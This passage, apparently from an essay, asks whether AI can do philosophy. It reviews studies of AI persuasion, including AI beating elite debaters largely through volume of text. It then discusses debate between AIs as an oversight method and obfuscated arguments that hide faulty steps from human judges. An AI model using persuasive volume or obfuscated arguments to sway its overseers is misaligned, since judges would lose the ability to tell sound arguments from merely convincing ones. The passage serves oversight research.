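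*Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) describes something closer to a PhilPapers survey for machines. An earlier survey had asked 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science how strongly they agreed with various statements about science. The new study had a language model impersonate each respondent and compared its answers with theirs. A model that did this perfectly could predict what different people believe but might still be unable to judge who was right, just as a philosopher might guess all her colleagues' views correctly in the PhilPapers metasurvey without knowing which were right.

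*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) tests leading models' legal reasoning on 489 US Supreme Court cases, each with the court's opinion and a dissent, and reports both abilities and limitations. Legal cases at least have official outcomes, but a majority of judges can outvote a minority that reasoned better.

Readers' impressions are a poor substitute for such tests. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review, cites research suggesting that GPT-3, a much older model, could write text that non-specialists found comparable to that of professional philosophers such as Daniel Dennett. Yet Bentham's Bulldog ranks today's far more capable models below PhD students at philosophy, though above most undergraduates. His ranking is also only an impression, but readers who took GPT-3 for Dennett had probably recognised Dennett's style and not the quality of his reasoning.

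None of these studies asked philosophers from rival schools to grade the same AI-written arguments without knowing who or what had written them. That would be a good test of the ladder's first step. If dualists and functionalists gave each argument similar marks, whichever side it supported, people could start training AIs on the reasoning both groups rated as good. If each group mostly rewarded its own side, there would be no neutral standard to start from.

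### Sound arguments and persuasive ones

Even a very good AI philosopher would be a risky adviser if people couldn't tell when it was wrong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and researched them in advance. They moved people 8.3 points further than a non-political chat did, and AI moved people 4.6 points further than they did.

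The debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They still lost by 4.1 points. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could produce. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters.

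These experiments measured how far people changed their minds, not whether they moved toward the truth. If the AI gave people more true and relevant facts, they may have been right to change their minds. The experiments also covered policy and charity, not philosophy. Still, the managers would be in much the same position as the participants, since they would hear a skilled case on a question whose answer they couldn't look up. Knowing more about an issue protected people only a little. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

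One way to protect the managers is *debate*, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. If both are equally persuasive, neither wins just by being more eloquent than a human. Researchers can test debate on questions with known answers by counting how often the judge chooses correctly, but they can't do this for consciousness or ethics. Debate also has a problem with *obfuscated arguments*, which are so complicated that people can't find the faulty step even if they suspect there is one. Cooper and colleagues, who point out this problem, think it is at least as serious in philosophy as elsewhere.

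The experiment with the slower AI suggests a simpler precaution. The managers could ask each AI for one short argument at a time and take a day to think about it before the other AI replies. This would give them less information to assess at once, though some good philosophical arguments are long.

They could also test their own judgement by having someone mix in arguments with known mistakes, such as the first critique of Aunt Dahlia's case, and counting how many they accept. If they accepted most of these, they would know not to trust their reactions to the AIs' other arguments. If they caught nearly all of them, they would have some reason to think they could make good use of an AI's help, at least when it made the kinds of mistakes that someone already knew how to plant.
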